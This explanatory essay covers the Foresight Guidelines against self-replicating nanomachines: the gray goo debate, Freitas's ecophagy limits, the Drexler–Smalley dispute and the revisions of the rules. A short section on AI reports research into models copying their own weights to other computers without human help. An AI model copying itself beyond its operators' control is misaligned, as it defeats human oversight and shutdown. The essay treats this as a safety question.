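# The Foresight Guidelines against self-replicating nanomachines as a precedent for AI

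## What was molecular nanotechnology, and what does it have to do with AI?

The Foresight Guidelines are voluntary safety rules for molecular nanotechnology, the proposed ability to build complex objects by placing molecules under programmed control. A small group around the Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, began drafting them in 1999 and reached draft version 6 in April 2006. The group asked developers to rule out machines that can copy themselves in the open environment, and to favor machines that cannot run or copy themselves unless people keep supplying instructions or materials. Nobody has yet been able to build either kind of machine. The guidelines are relevant to AI because researchers are now testing whether AI systems can copy themselves from computer to computer, and the nanotechnologists tried to settle a similar question before any such machine existed.

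The idea of molecular nanotechnology comes mostly from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer. He set it out for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and for engineers in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. In 1986 he and Christine Peterson also founded the Foresight Institute to promote the technology and study its risks. He took part in the 1999 workshop that led to the first draft of the guidelines but has since left the organization, according to the Foresight Institute's *From Feynman to Nanofactories*. Drexler also wrote a 2019 report on AI for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Foresight Institute now lists both secure AI and nanotechnology among its focus areas.

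### Building with molecules

Most of what companies sell as nanotechnology has little to do with Drexler's idea. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (draft version 6), Neil Jacobstein (2006) gives the usual examples, which are carbon nanotubes, buckyballs (ball-shaped cages of 60 carbon atoms) and branching polymers called dendrimers. These particles measure less than 100 nanometers, or billionths of a meter, and at that size carbon can be stronger than diamond or conduct electricity. But they are passive and don't make anything. Their dangers are those of a dust or a chemical, since people may inhale them, or they may cross the skin or the barrier between blood and brain. Jacobstein expected industrial hygiene and updated regulation to handle most of these dangers.

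The guidelines deal mainly with programmable, molecular-scale machinery that makes other things. Physics World's *the future of nanotechnology* calls this "radical" nanotechnology, to distinguish it from the "evolutionary" kind already on its way to market.

For the radical kind of nanotechnology, Drexler proposed holding a reactive molecule, positioning it to within about a tenth of a nanometer, and letting it bond to the workpiece only at that spot. Popular accounts describe this as building "atom by atom", which Drexler considers inaccurate, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that looked into the subject. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997) describes the steps for diamond. A diamond surface is normally coated with hydrogen atoms, which keep it inert. One tool pulls off two neighboring hydrogens, leaving two unused bonds. A second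 tool brings up a pair of carbon atoms, which attach to those bonds and stay behind when the tool withdraws. Building a machine would take a few hundred million repetitions, with no atom out of place.

In May 2026 a team at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reported doing something close to this on silicon. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert et al., 2026) describes a surface dotted with tall molecules, each carrying two carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. A flat silicon chip hangs above the surface. The team exposed two bonds on the chip, removed the iodine from one molecule, and brought the chip and molecule together in steps of 50 trillionths of a meter until the carbon pair stuck to the chip. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. By adding a second pair to the first they made chains of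 four carbon atoms, and their largest pattern contained 18. Ralph Merkle, one of the coauthors, attended the 1999 workshop and helped revise the guidelines.

This is real progress, but it is still very far from a working machine. Thirteen failures in 197 is about one in fifteen, while the 1997 article put the tolerable rate at less than one in a billion. The experiments also ran at four degrees above absolute zero, one placement at a time. Even Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for cryonics supporters, who have good reason to hope for molecular repair machines, concedes that the experiments do not amount to a molecular assembler.

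Others doubt that this research will lead to the machines Drexler described. The physicist Richard Jones, in *The slow road to digital matter*, argues that Drexler took the wrong lesson from living cells, whose molecular machines work by exploiting constant jostling in warm water and look nothing like tiny gears. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and early enthusiast, came to a similar view, writing in a 2026 update to his notebook *Nanotechnology* (1995) that molecular technology keeps improving, but not along Drexler's lines. The Ottawa results answer one old objection, that a tool could never release a reactive fragment at the right place, but they don't refute Jones's larger point.

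Nobody has ever had to give up a working self-copying nanomachine to comply with the Foresight Guidelines.

### Why the machines had to copy themselves

An assembler is a proposed molecular machine that builds structures, possibly including copies of itself, by positioning reactive molecules. It would be something like a robot arm 100 nanometers long, plus its controls. One assembler on its own would be nearly useless because it would place too few molecules at a time to build much.

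In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, a paper for a Foresight conference, J. Storrs Hall worked through a simple example of a machine made of about ten million atoms. The machine makes a million small movements a second and needs ten thousand of them to put one atom in place, so it places 100 atoms a second. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so one machine would take about 16 trillion years to produce a gram.

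But the machine can also build a second machine. That takes 10⁷ × 10⁴ = 10¹¹ movements, or 10⁵ seconds, which is about 28 hours. The two machines then build two more. After *n* rounds there are 2ⁿ machines, so sixty rounds, which take about 69 days, give slightly more than 10¹⁸, or a billion billion. Together they place 10²⁰ atoms a second, the level Hall chose as the start of useful output, and can make the gram in eight minutes. Hall concluded that without self-replication, the direct output of molecular manufacturing would stay microscopic.

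Drexler described faster replication in *Engines of Creation*. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reproduce his estimate that a replicator with a billion atoms, handling a million atoms a second, would copy itself in a thousand seconds, roughly as fast as a bacterium. At that rate, one machine would become about 69 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. In the scheme that Freitas and Merkle describe, the machines first copy themselves in a bath of special chemicals until the supply runs out or a new chemical signals a change of task, and then they make products.

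MIT Technology Review used the potato to illustrate the economic appeal of self-replication. A potato contains extraordinarily intricate molecular machinery but costs next to nothing, because potatoes make more potatoes from soil, water, air and sunlight. The danger is that these resources are everywhere, so a machine that could live on them would not need a chemical bath or human approval. The fear that such machines might spread and consume living matter became known as gray goo.

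Hall's arithmetic doesn't require such a machine, though. His simple assembler is an arm with a radio-like receiver, and it moves only as instructions arrive. He counts a system as self-replicating even when its raw materials, energy and control all come from outside, and such a system doubles just as fast. So the productivity that made people want replicators came from copying, and the guidelines depend on the fact that a system can copy itself without being independent.

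### What counts as an autonomous replicator

Jacobstein defined an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both (1) machinery for processing materials and making parts, sufficient to build a device like itself, and (2) design instructions, along with mechanisms for interpreting them, sufficient to direct that work. A machine that lacks either is not an autonomous replicator.

A bacterium meets both conditions. Its enzymes and ribosomes can make every part of a new cell, and it reads the plan from its own DNA without help.

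A desktop printer can't build a copy of itself. If someone loaded it with complete engineering drawings of itself, it could print them on paper but not build the machine they describe. A 3D printer can make some of its own plastic parts, but it can't make its motors or chips, and a person still has to assemble it.

A set of blacksmith's tools is the most instructive of the three. With a hammer, an anvil, tongs and a fire, a smith can make another hammer and another pair of tongs. Jacobstein mentions blacksmiths' tools as an example of simple tools that make more complex ones. The tools provide most of the fabricating ability, but the smith has to swing the hammer and know what to make, so the tools can't copy themselves without the smith.

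An engineer can create the same sort of dependence on purpose. A dependent design is one that cannot run, or cannot copy itself, without an outside input. Jacobstein recommends two kinds for replicators. In a broadcast architecture, the machine stores no building plan and acts only on instructions that people send it, as Hall's arm does. In a vitamin architecture, the machine needs a part, fuel or substance that its surroundings do not contain.

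The vitamin case fits the two-part definition badly. A machine that has a full set of tools and a full plan but needs some exotic fuel seems to meet both conditions, yet Jacobstein places it among the "inherently safe" designs. A bacterium needs food too, so what matters is whether the surroundings supply the missing input, which the definition leaves out.

Drexler and others came to prefer the nanofactory, a fixed factory the size of a desktop appliance or larger that holds its molecular machines in place. Jacobstein compares a machine removed from the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. A nanofactory could still make the parts of another nanofactory, but it would need plenty of outside help. Drexler and the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix call such a system autoproductive.

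### Copying in AI

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's computers. Users send requests to the provider, which can turn a customer away or shut the model down. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Once people have copies, the publisher has no practical way to recall them.

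AI self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on other computers without a person doing it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists what must be copied: the weights, the application code around them, and the runtime environment, which is the supporting software the rest needs to start. Copying files is easy, but the system also has to get access to its own weights, find a machine powerful enough to run them, and start everything there without help.

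Evidence is mixed on how close current AI systems are to replicating themselves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes two 2025 studies that point in opposite directions, neither of which shows a system that keeps copying itself against realistic obstacles. The more recent *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports a chain of copies across machines in different places. It also separates the danger of a person deliberately releasing a self-copying AI from the danger of an AI agent starting to copy itself on its own. Some scientists have proposed making AI self-replication an international red line, a limit that states or developers agree never to cross.

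Jacobstein had already likened nanomachines to software, comparing the problem of people who might abuse replicators with the problem of people who write computer viruses. Extending the comparison to AI models is an inference from the definitions, and it only partly holds. A file of weights on a disk is inert until a computer runs it, like the light bulb out of its socket. But computers are everywhere, whereas a vitamin design works as a safeguard only because the vitamin is missing from the surroundings. A hosted model looks more like a dependent design, as long as the weights stay with the provider.

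The timing also differs, because the people who met in 1999 were choosing among machines that existed only as designs, while AI developers already have products, customers and competitors. Can a field agree in advance to build only machines that need outside inputs, and would the same agreement work for AI?

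## What was gray goo, and how well founded was the fear?

Drexler used the name gray goo in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he gave the idea two paragraphs and a note. He wasn't the first to worry about machines that might copy themselves out of control. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace the concern to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson, and the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem had imagined a planet overrun by swarms of tiny robots in 1964. But the later debate was mostly about Drexler's version.

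Drexler claimed that early replicators could out-compete living things. Artificial plants with leaves no better than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real plants. Tough artificial "bacteria" that ate anything could blow around like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He thought a simple laboratory accident might start this, and warned, "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." He used the name "gray goo" to make the point that replicators could out-compete all life and still be less inspiring than crabgrass, though they need not be gray or gooey.

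### The bottle of chemicals

The book's best-known calculation comes from a different chapter and concerns a different machine, a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. Drexler imagined the number of replicators doubling every thousand seconds, which would produce about 69 billion in ten hours. They would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. Four hours later, they would outweigh the Sun and all the planets.

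The figures are fairly accurate. If most of a machine's billion atoms are carbon, it weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and the whole population after ten hours weighs 1.4 milligrams, about as much as a coarse grain of sand. The population reaches a ton after 66 doublings, or 18 hours, and the mass of the Earth after 138, or 38 hours. The last step is slightly off, though the error doesn't matter. The Sun is about 333,000 times as heavy as the Earth, so reaching its mass takes 18 more doublings, or about five hours, not four.

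The first assumption to fail is that the machines have unlimited raw materials. A kilogram of usable chemicals would run out after about 55 doublings, between fifteen and sixteen hours in. Drexler acknowledged at the end of the passage that the bottle would have run dry long before the machines outweighed any astronomical body.

The doubling example shows how fast a machine could multiply if it were supplied with enough materials and energy. Gray goo would also have to feed itself outdoors, and the example doesn't establish whether any machine could. Readers who combined the two chapters pictured a machine that multiplied as fast as the first described and consumed what the second described, but the book contained no worked-out design for one.

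### Joy's essay and Freitas's reply

In April 2000 Wired published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, the cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy worried about robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines because all of them might copy themselves, so that one could become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, recounts that Joy wanted people to "relinquish" the emerging biological, information and nanotechnologies, and that his essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had been discussing for decades.

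Joy expected people to call him a Luddite. One of the warnings he took seriously came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, though Joy added that he was no apologist for Kaczynski. *The Invisible Future*, a reply from John Seely Brown, grants that Joy was no Luddite and notes that Joy invoked the atomic scientists while insisting that the new threat was different in kind.

Within weeks, Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, had tried to quantify the danger. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), he renamed the scenario "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment, and asked what would limit it.

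Freitas first considered how fast a replicator could copy itself. The smallest one he thought plausible would have about 70 million atoms, with two mechanical arms and a simple computer, and would copy itself in about 100 seconds, ten times as fast as Drexler's. He also considered a copying time of one second but thought it probably unachievable, because arms moving that quickly would heat the machine and make it less reliable.

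All the living matter on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, and 23 percent of that is carbon, enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators. One replicator weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. If every new part starts work as soon as it is finished, the population grows as e^(t/τ), where τ is the copying time. The time to convert everything is then

t = τ × ln(final mass ÷ starting mass) = 100 × ln(7 × 10³²) ≈ 7,600 seconds,

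or a little over two hours. If each machine has to be complete before it starts work, the same job takes 109 doublings, or about three hours.

This calculation assumes that replicators are always next to fresh food. But a cloud that starts in one place and drifts on the wind at ten meters a second would take about a month to cover the globe. An attacker with a million release points could cut that to 40 minutes. Replicators inside a dense mass can't reach food, so if only those at the edge keep copying, the growth is no longer exponential. The designs Freitas looked at also contain far more sulfur than living things or rocks do, and a shortage of it could slow copying by a factor of up to 41.

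The most important limit in the paper is heat. Drexler had estimated that building a kilogram of diamond-like machinery would release about 100 megajoules if the designers made no special effort to save energy. If replicators released that much heat per kilogram all over the planet within two hours, they would burn the living matter before they could consume it. Freitas calculated that they would need about 20 months to consume it all if they were to warm the Earth by only 4°C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection. Faster goo would therefore be easy to detect by its heat, and slower goo would leave time for a response. Very slow goo would also have to consume between 0.4 and 10 percent of all living matter every year to outpace regrowth.

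I think... no single figure matters more here than the 100 megajoules.

In Freitas's calculations, the time replicators need to consume the biosphere falls in proportion to the energy needed to build each kilogram of them. If they warm the Earth by 4°C, they finish in about two months at 10 megajoules per kilogram, and in about 14 hours at 0.1 megajoules, which Drexler considered theoretically possible. Freitas answered that no known design came close to such efficiency, and that after eons of evolution living things still spend about 38 megajoules for every kilogram of carbon they take up. That is a sensible forecast about early machines, but physics doesn't guarantee that replicators would remain so inefficient.

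The airborne version, which Freitas called gray dust, is more worrying. These machines would build themselves from gases in the air and run on sunlight. Ignoring the time they need to spread around the world, Freitas found that the descendants of one machine could block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2.0 days. Anyone who noticed the machines only at 1 percent would have about three and a half hours to act. Freitas still thought early detection was possible, because better dust monitors might find the machines when they were less than a hundred-millionth that numerous. He also proposed a defense in which a million sites around the world would each launch 88 kilograms of non-replicating nanorobots. These would carry nets fine enough to strain the dust out of the atmosphere in about a day.

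### Would the defense be worse?

Defenders have some advantages in this analysis. Suppose a defending nanorobot needs one second to disable a replicator that takes 100 seconds to copy itself. By Freitas's formula, which divides the first time by the second, a defending force weighing 1 percent as much as the replicators can stop their numbers from growing. Defenders can also stockpile nanorobots in advance, and wrecking a complicated machine usually takes less effort than making one.

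Most of this stops helping if the replicators' designer wants destruction more than growth. The machines could multiply quietly, stop copying, and then all attack at once. Catching them before the attack would require extensive surveillance. In Freitas's example, inspecting every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year would take 10²¹ nanorobots and about 10 gigawatts of power.

In late 2000, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Joy called such a shield "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". His objection is fair, because the defense needs the same technology as the attack, working everywhere and all the time, and somebody has to control it.

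Freitas and Merkle thought that giving up the research would be worse. They expected a ban to fail by slowing the responsible groups who would otherwise develop defenses. They quote Glenn Reynolds, who pointed out that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and later came under bombardment by German missiles. One law passed some seventy years earlier does little to explain the bombardment. But the general point is stronger, and by late 2003 Joy himself was talking about the need to "give the good guys a head start".

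Readers on an internet mailing list also had doubts. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate full of generalities, then raised several concerns. A further reply in the thread, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, argued that goo would arrive late in any arms race. The first nanoweapons to matter would be weapons such as jet fighters made of diamond-like material, followed by mass-produced nuclear weapons. On this view, there might be no safe path to nanotechnology even if Freitas was right in every detail.

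### Five abilities in one small package

Freitas judged that gray goo was "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group where Chris Phoenix was director of research, gave the clearest explanation of why. In a passage reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the Center says a runaway replicator would have to combine five capabilities in one small device: mobility, a shell, control, metabolism and fabrication.

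A replicator that can't move uses up whatever it is sitting on and stops. Drifting on the wind takes no energy, but the machine can't control where it lands. Powered flight needs an engine and fuel, and Freitas estimated that a flyer this small could reach only about ten meters a second, no faster than the wind.

The shell has to keep out ultraviolet light and stray chemicals while letting raw materials in. It can also be heavy. In Freitas's gray dust, the working core is 59 nanometers in radius and needs a layer of graphite 215 nanometers thick to survive long enough in sunlight. The finished machine weighs about a hundred times as much as its core, and every copy needs all of that extra material.

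Control means a complete set of blueprints and a computer to interpret them, which take up a lot of room even at the molecular scale. In the 1986 sketch that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, Drexler allowed roughly 100 million atoms for a simple computer, out of fewer than 150 million for all the parts he listed.

Metabolism, the ability to break down whatever chemicals are around into simple feedstock, is probably the hardest. The replicator in Drexler's bottle receives suitable molecules, but one in a forest would have to break down wood, wax, soil and insects, each of which may need different tools. Even the fastest-growing bacteria can digest only certain foods, and only at the right temperature and acidity.

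Manufacturers want fabrication, the ability to turn feedstock into new machinery. They have no use for a product that can also move around and digest leaves, so gray goo seems very unlikely to arise by accident. A factory fault can break a machine or make it produce the wrong thing, but it won't create a complex working ability that nobody designed. The extra abilities also hinder each other, since each one adds atoms and therefore copying time.

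The Center concluded that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk" of accidental goo. That goes a little too far, because bacteria have all five abilities, so the combination is clearly possible in some form. Freitas also left open a middle case, in which researchers deliberately try to create general-purpose artificial life, perhaps with genetic algorithms, which vary designs automatically and keep the best ones. They might end up with a forager that no one had designed. That could reasonably be called an accident, though it would take a long and unusual research program.

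The Center was much more worried about people making goo on purpose. It saw almost no military or commercial value in goo, but thought a blackmailer might use it. It was also concerned about hobbyists, because some people had already found it hard to resist releasing computer viruses, which also copy themselves.

### Smalley's objection

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, thought all of this was irrelevant because assemblers couldn't work. *Engines of Creation* had first drawn him to nanotechnology. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, he asked how soon we would see the robots Drexler envisaged and replied, "The simple answer is never."

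Smalley had two main arguments against assemblers. The first, the "fat fingers" problem, was that a chemical reaction depends on the positions of many neighboring atoms, so an assembler would need many fingers to control them all. Since fingers are made of atoms too, they wouldn't fit into the tiny space where the reaction happens. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom would often bond to the finger holding it, so the assembler couldn't release it in the right place.

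Drexler and several colleagues, including Freitas, Hall and Merkle, replied later that year that many reactions need only two reactants, so a machine can hold one still and bring up the other on a single tool. They also argued that neither problem can be fundamental, because the ribosome, the structure in cells that builds proteins, puts molecules together in a precise order without running into either one.

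The argument reached its height in December 2003 in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler complained that Smalley was attacking a straw man. He said he had always proposed to position reactive molecules, never to grip individual atoms with fingers, and he compared his assemblers to enzymes and ribosomes.

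Smalley used the comparison against Drexler. Enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, he wrote, so they can't make anything that is unstable in water, and biology has never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He asked where an assembler that contained enzymes would get them, and how it would replace damaged ones. An assembler that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries, and he asked Drexler to explain what it was.

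Drexler answered that the design was mechanical. Conveyors and positioning devices, rather than water and random motion, would bring the reactants together, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the engineers could change the conditions or choose another target. He added that a nanofactory would contain no living cells and no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots".

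Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but said that most of the time it would be the wrong one. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "a very, very short list". Anything better, he argued, would need a tool much like an enzyme, which would need a liquid to work in.

The Ottawa experiments of 2026, which used no enzyme or water, are hard to reconcile with the idea that the sticky fingers problem is a universal law. But they demonstrated only one kind of transfer, so Smalley's later and better objection remains open.

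Smalley's argument also has less to do with gray goo than it may seem. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that both finger problems are objections to building with positioned molecules, not to self-replication. If Smalley was right, nobody will make replicators out of diamond. But bacteria copy themselves in water, and he conceded that a water-based nanobot might be possible, though it would have many weaknesses and limits on what it could do.

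Both men also had a stake in what the public believed. Smalley feared that talk of nanobots would make people stop supporting nanotechnology. Drexler thought that falsely assuring the public that such machines were impossible would eventually produce a backlash, and that the possibility of abuse was a reason for the United States and its allies to do more research.

### The Prince and the Royal Society

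By then gray goo was a popular subject. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* was about a swarm of escaped nanobots. ETC, one of the watchdog groups Hughes describes, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research, which would have covered the passive particles already on sale as well as Drexler's machines. In Britain, Prince Charles asked the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, to consider the "enormous environmental and social risks" of nanotechnology in a report it was planning. Newspapers responded with extensive commentary on gray goo.

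The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, on July 29, 2004. They judged that self-replicating machines were too far in the future to concern regulators.

This claim was more modest than Smalley's. A regulator can reasonably ignore a machine that nobody knows how to build, and twenty-two years later such a machine still doesn't exist. But a judgment about timing has to be revisited as the technology improves. It also doesn't help engineers choose between designs, and the Foresight group wanted to reach those engineers.

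### What Drexler regretted

Seven weeks before the British report, Phoenix and Drexler had published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines. The Institute of Physics, which published it, announced that Drexler had slain the gray goo myth. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) was only slightly more restrained, and blamed an "overactive fear" of goo. Some newspapers reported that Drexler, who had raised the alarm, now thought there was nothing to worry about.

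Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the gray goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" but repeated that physical law did not forbid runaway replication. He argued that nobody had a reason to do the difficult engineering a runaway replicator would require, because systems without self-replication would be simpler and more efficient.

Drexler regretted the name "gray goo." In 1986 he had feared that enthusiasm for nanotechnology's benefits would lead people to ignore its risks, so he sketched a worst case. He hadn't expected swarms of nanobugs to take over the popular image of the field, or "nanotechnology" to become the label for a wide range of almost unrelated research. Scientists in those other areas wanted nothing to do with gray goo, and Drexler thought some of them distanced themselves from it by wrongly denying that his original ideas were possible.

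If he could start again, Drexler would still have written about the dangers, but he would have used a duller phrase than "gray goo". He suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He would also have started earlier to describe molecular manufacturing as the work of desktop factories. People might then have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet that, like a printer, stays in one place.

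His duller phrase also changes the claim. The 1986 warning was about a laboratory accident, while "deliberately engineered" implies that a person is to blame. Drexler now said the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technology under economic and military competition. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology made the same change to his old sentence about accidents, warning instead against "criminally irresponsible misuse of powerful technologies".

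The case against accidental gray goo is good. A useful factory machine lacks most of what a replicator would need in the wild, and this is true whether or not Smalley was right about chemistry or Freitas about heat. Nobody found a comparable argument against gray goo built deliberately. Freitas's limits would make an attack slower and easier to see, but that would help only if someone was watching and had prepared a defense. This was a problem for voluntary safety rules, because the engineers most likely to follow them were also the least likely to build gray goo.

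## What did the Foresight Guidelines require, and why were they voluntary?

The drafters knew that a voluntary rule wouldn't stop a determined attacker. They wanted to cover most of the risks of ordinary research and manufacturing, and to reduce the risk of deliberate abuse as far as they could. Between 2000 and 2006 they tightened and reworded the rules several times, but they never called for a ban or a treaty.

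### From Monterey to version 6

People around the Foresight Institute discussed safety rules for about ten years before writing any. David Forrest, who later helped review the guidelines, had suggested that interested parties could agree on standards for safe designs and for testing hazardous assemblers.

The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing (IMM) sponsored a workshop in Monterey, California, on February 19–21, 1999. The twelve participants were Drexler, Christine Peterson, Ralph Merkle, James Bennett, Greg Burch, Tanya Jones, Mark Miller, Ed Niehaus, Pat Parker, Philippe Van Nedervelde, IMM chairman Neil Jacobstein and University of Tennessee law professor Glenn Reynolds. They planned to review a draft of the guidelines among themselves, discuss it at Foresight meetings during 1999, and then post it on the web. They hoped that organizations funding nanotechnology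 research would adopt the guidelines.

The group was still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when Bill Joy's essay came out in April 2000. Freitas criticized the draft, and Merkle and Jacobstein revised it. In May the group invited Joy to a discussion of version 3.6, and he suggested using insurance to reward developers who followed the rules. The Foresight Institute published version 3.7 in June 2000 and invited readers to comment on it line by line.

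Jacobstein did most of the later work. He rewrote the whole text in 2004 as version 4, presented version 5 in October 2005, and finished draft version 6 in April 2006. The Foresight Institute's announcement, signed by Christine, appeared on the morning Forrest was to speak at a US Senate committee meeting on nanotechnology. By then the commenters included Joy, Freitas, Phoenix and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Jacobstein thought few of the participants would agree with all of the guidelines. *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*, his abstract for a Foresight conference, lists the technical strengths and weaknesses of the safeguards among its open questions.

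### The rules of June 2000

The most important rule in version 3.7 was "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." It is the first of seven development principles and the only one with the word "must". The others describe what developers "should" do, or what the group "discouraged".

This rule allowed a company to build a replicator and let it copy itself a billion times in a tank of special chemicals. But because of the word "capable", the company would break the rule if the replicator could live on soil, however strong the tank was. Biologists similarly distinguish physical containment, which keeps an organism in the laboratory, from biological containment, which relies on an organism that couldn't survive outside. The Foresight group wanted something like biological containment.

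The group also tried to prevent replicators from evolving. Evolution could undo the other safeguards, because a machine that depended on an artificial substance might eventually have a descendant that didn't need it. Version 3.7 discouraged both evolution in self-replicating manufacturing systems and mutation outside sealed laboratories, and called for error-free copying of information.

No copying process is perfect. When a cell miscopies one letter of its DNA, the result often still works, and natural selection can act on the difference. The drafters therefore added a more practical rule that any replicator carrying its own building plan should store it in encrypted form. A single copying error would turn the decoded plan into gibberish, making the bad copy useless rather than slightly different. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freeman Dyson found encryption the most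 interesting idea in the guidelines, and wondered whether living cells had evolved something like it to keep viruses from hijacking their machinery. He also thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", though he noted that the group could relax them later.

Encryption of this kind protects against accidents. It would do little against an engineer who had the key and wanted to change the plan.

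The guidelines also called for replication systems to produce audit trails, and for designs to limit proliferation and make any replicating system traceable. Developers were supposed to keep their designs from leaking. The Foresight Institute wanted designs to include built-in safety mechanisms but didn't require any particular one. Its examples included dependence on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" or on broadcast instructions, programmed termination dates, and routing control signals through the whole device so that a piece that broke off wouldn't work by itself.

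The group wanted to restrict the ability to do molecular manufacturing, "whenever possible", to responsible developers who had agreed to the guidelines. It did not want to restrict the products in the same way, so a customer could buy a bicycle made in a molecular factory without agreeing to anything, but couldn't buy the factory. The group also wanted developers who refused the guidelines to have a harder time getting patents, technology and customers.

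Insurance discounts were another incentive. A developer that certified its compliance would pay a lower premium, so breaking the rules would cost money even if no law forbade it. This would work only if insurers could price an accident that has never happened and developers needed insurance. The Foresight Guidelines compare the scheme to car insurance, but drivers need car insurance because the law requires it.

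### The stricter rule of 2004

In version 4 of the guidelines, Jacobstein added the rule "Molecular manufacturing system designs make no use of self-replicating machines." He based it on Phoenix and Drexler's argument that factories could do the work without such machines. Under the 2000 guidelines, developers had to make sure that a replicator couldn't copy itself outdoors. After 2004, they also needed a good reason to have a replicator at all.

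The guidelines made an exception for "approved and controlled circumstances". Jacobstein didn't name anyone who could give the approval. He recommended to governments that regulators provide approvals "when necessary", but no regulator had that job because the machines didn't exist. In practice, a company that wanted to use the exception in 2004 would have had to approve itself.

The Foresight Institute also published stricter conditions for any replicators that developers still built. Each had to have "absolute requirements" for something "available only where deliberately provided to enable operation of the machine". This could be information, human intervention, special surroundings, a material, a component or an exotic source of energy. In 2000, such dependence had been one of several recommended features. Jacobstein also tightened the rule on evolution. The group had only "discouraged"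 it in 2000, but version 4 required replicators to be incapable of evolving. The list no longer included termination dates or the special routing of control signals.

However, Jacobstein's definition of a self-replicating machine in version 4 conflicted with the "absolute requirements" rule. By that definition, the machine carries its own building instructions, so it doesn't need anyone to send them. Yet one way for a self-replicating machine to comply with the rule was to depend on "externally supplied information". Under a strict reading, a machine that complied this way was no longer self-replicating, so the rule didn't apply to it.

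Jacobstein mostly fixed this in version 6 by renaming the old definition "autonomous replicator" and treating non-autonomous replicators separately. He still held that manufacturing needed no autonomous replicators, but he now thought that responsible organizations might use non-autonomous ones, under controlled circumstances, for medicine, environmental monitoring and some security work. He suggested that defenders might also need them to respond quickly to an attack. The 2006 text is therefore clearer than the 2004 text and somewhat more permissive, because its main objection is to autonomy rather than copying.

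### Keeping score

Jacobstein had noticed that companies and government agencies used self-assessment in quality-control programs such as Six Sigma, and he borrowed the idea for version 4. He turned the guidelines into three scorecards, on which users rated their compliance with each statement from 0 to 5. The scorecard for professionals had eight statements. Researchers were to think about health and the environment in advance, consider a product's whole life cycle, and settle disputes about feasibility quickly and openly. The industry scorecard, also with eight statements, contained the "absolute requirements" rule and the rules on encryption and audit trails. The government scorecard had eleven statements, on subjects such as legal liability, insurance discounts and research on defenses.

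Adding up the points was a poor way to measure danger. Suppose a company uses replicators in its factory without approval and designs them to survive outdoors. It gets zero on the three industry statements it violates, but it can still get 25 points out of 40 if it does everything else well. A company that has never built a replicator would get the same score if it took no precautions with its nanotubes, kept no audit trails and didn't encrypt its instructions.

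Jacobstein didn't expect precise scoring yet and mainly wanted organizations to start assessing themselves. But in a July 2005 lecture, the lawyer Martine Rothblatt complained that the guidelines lacked guidance on what to do with a score.

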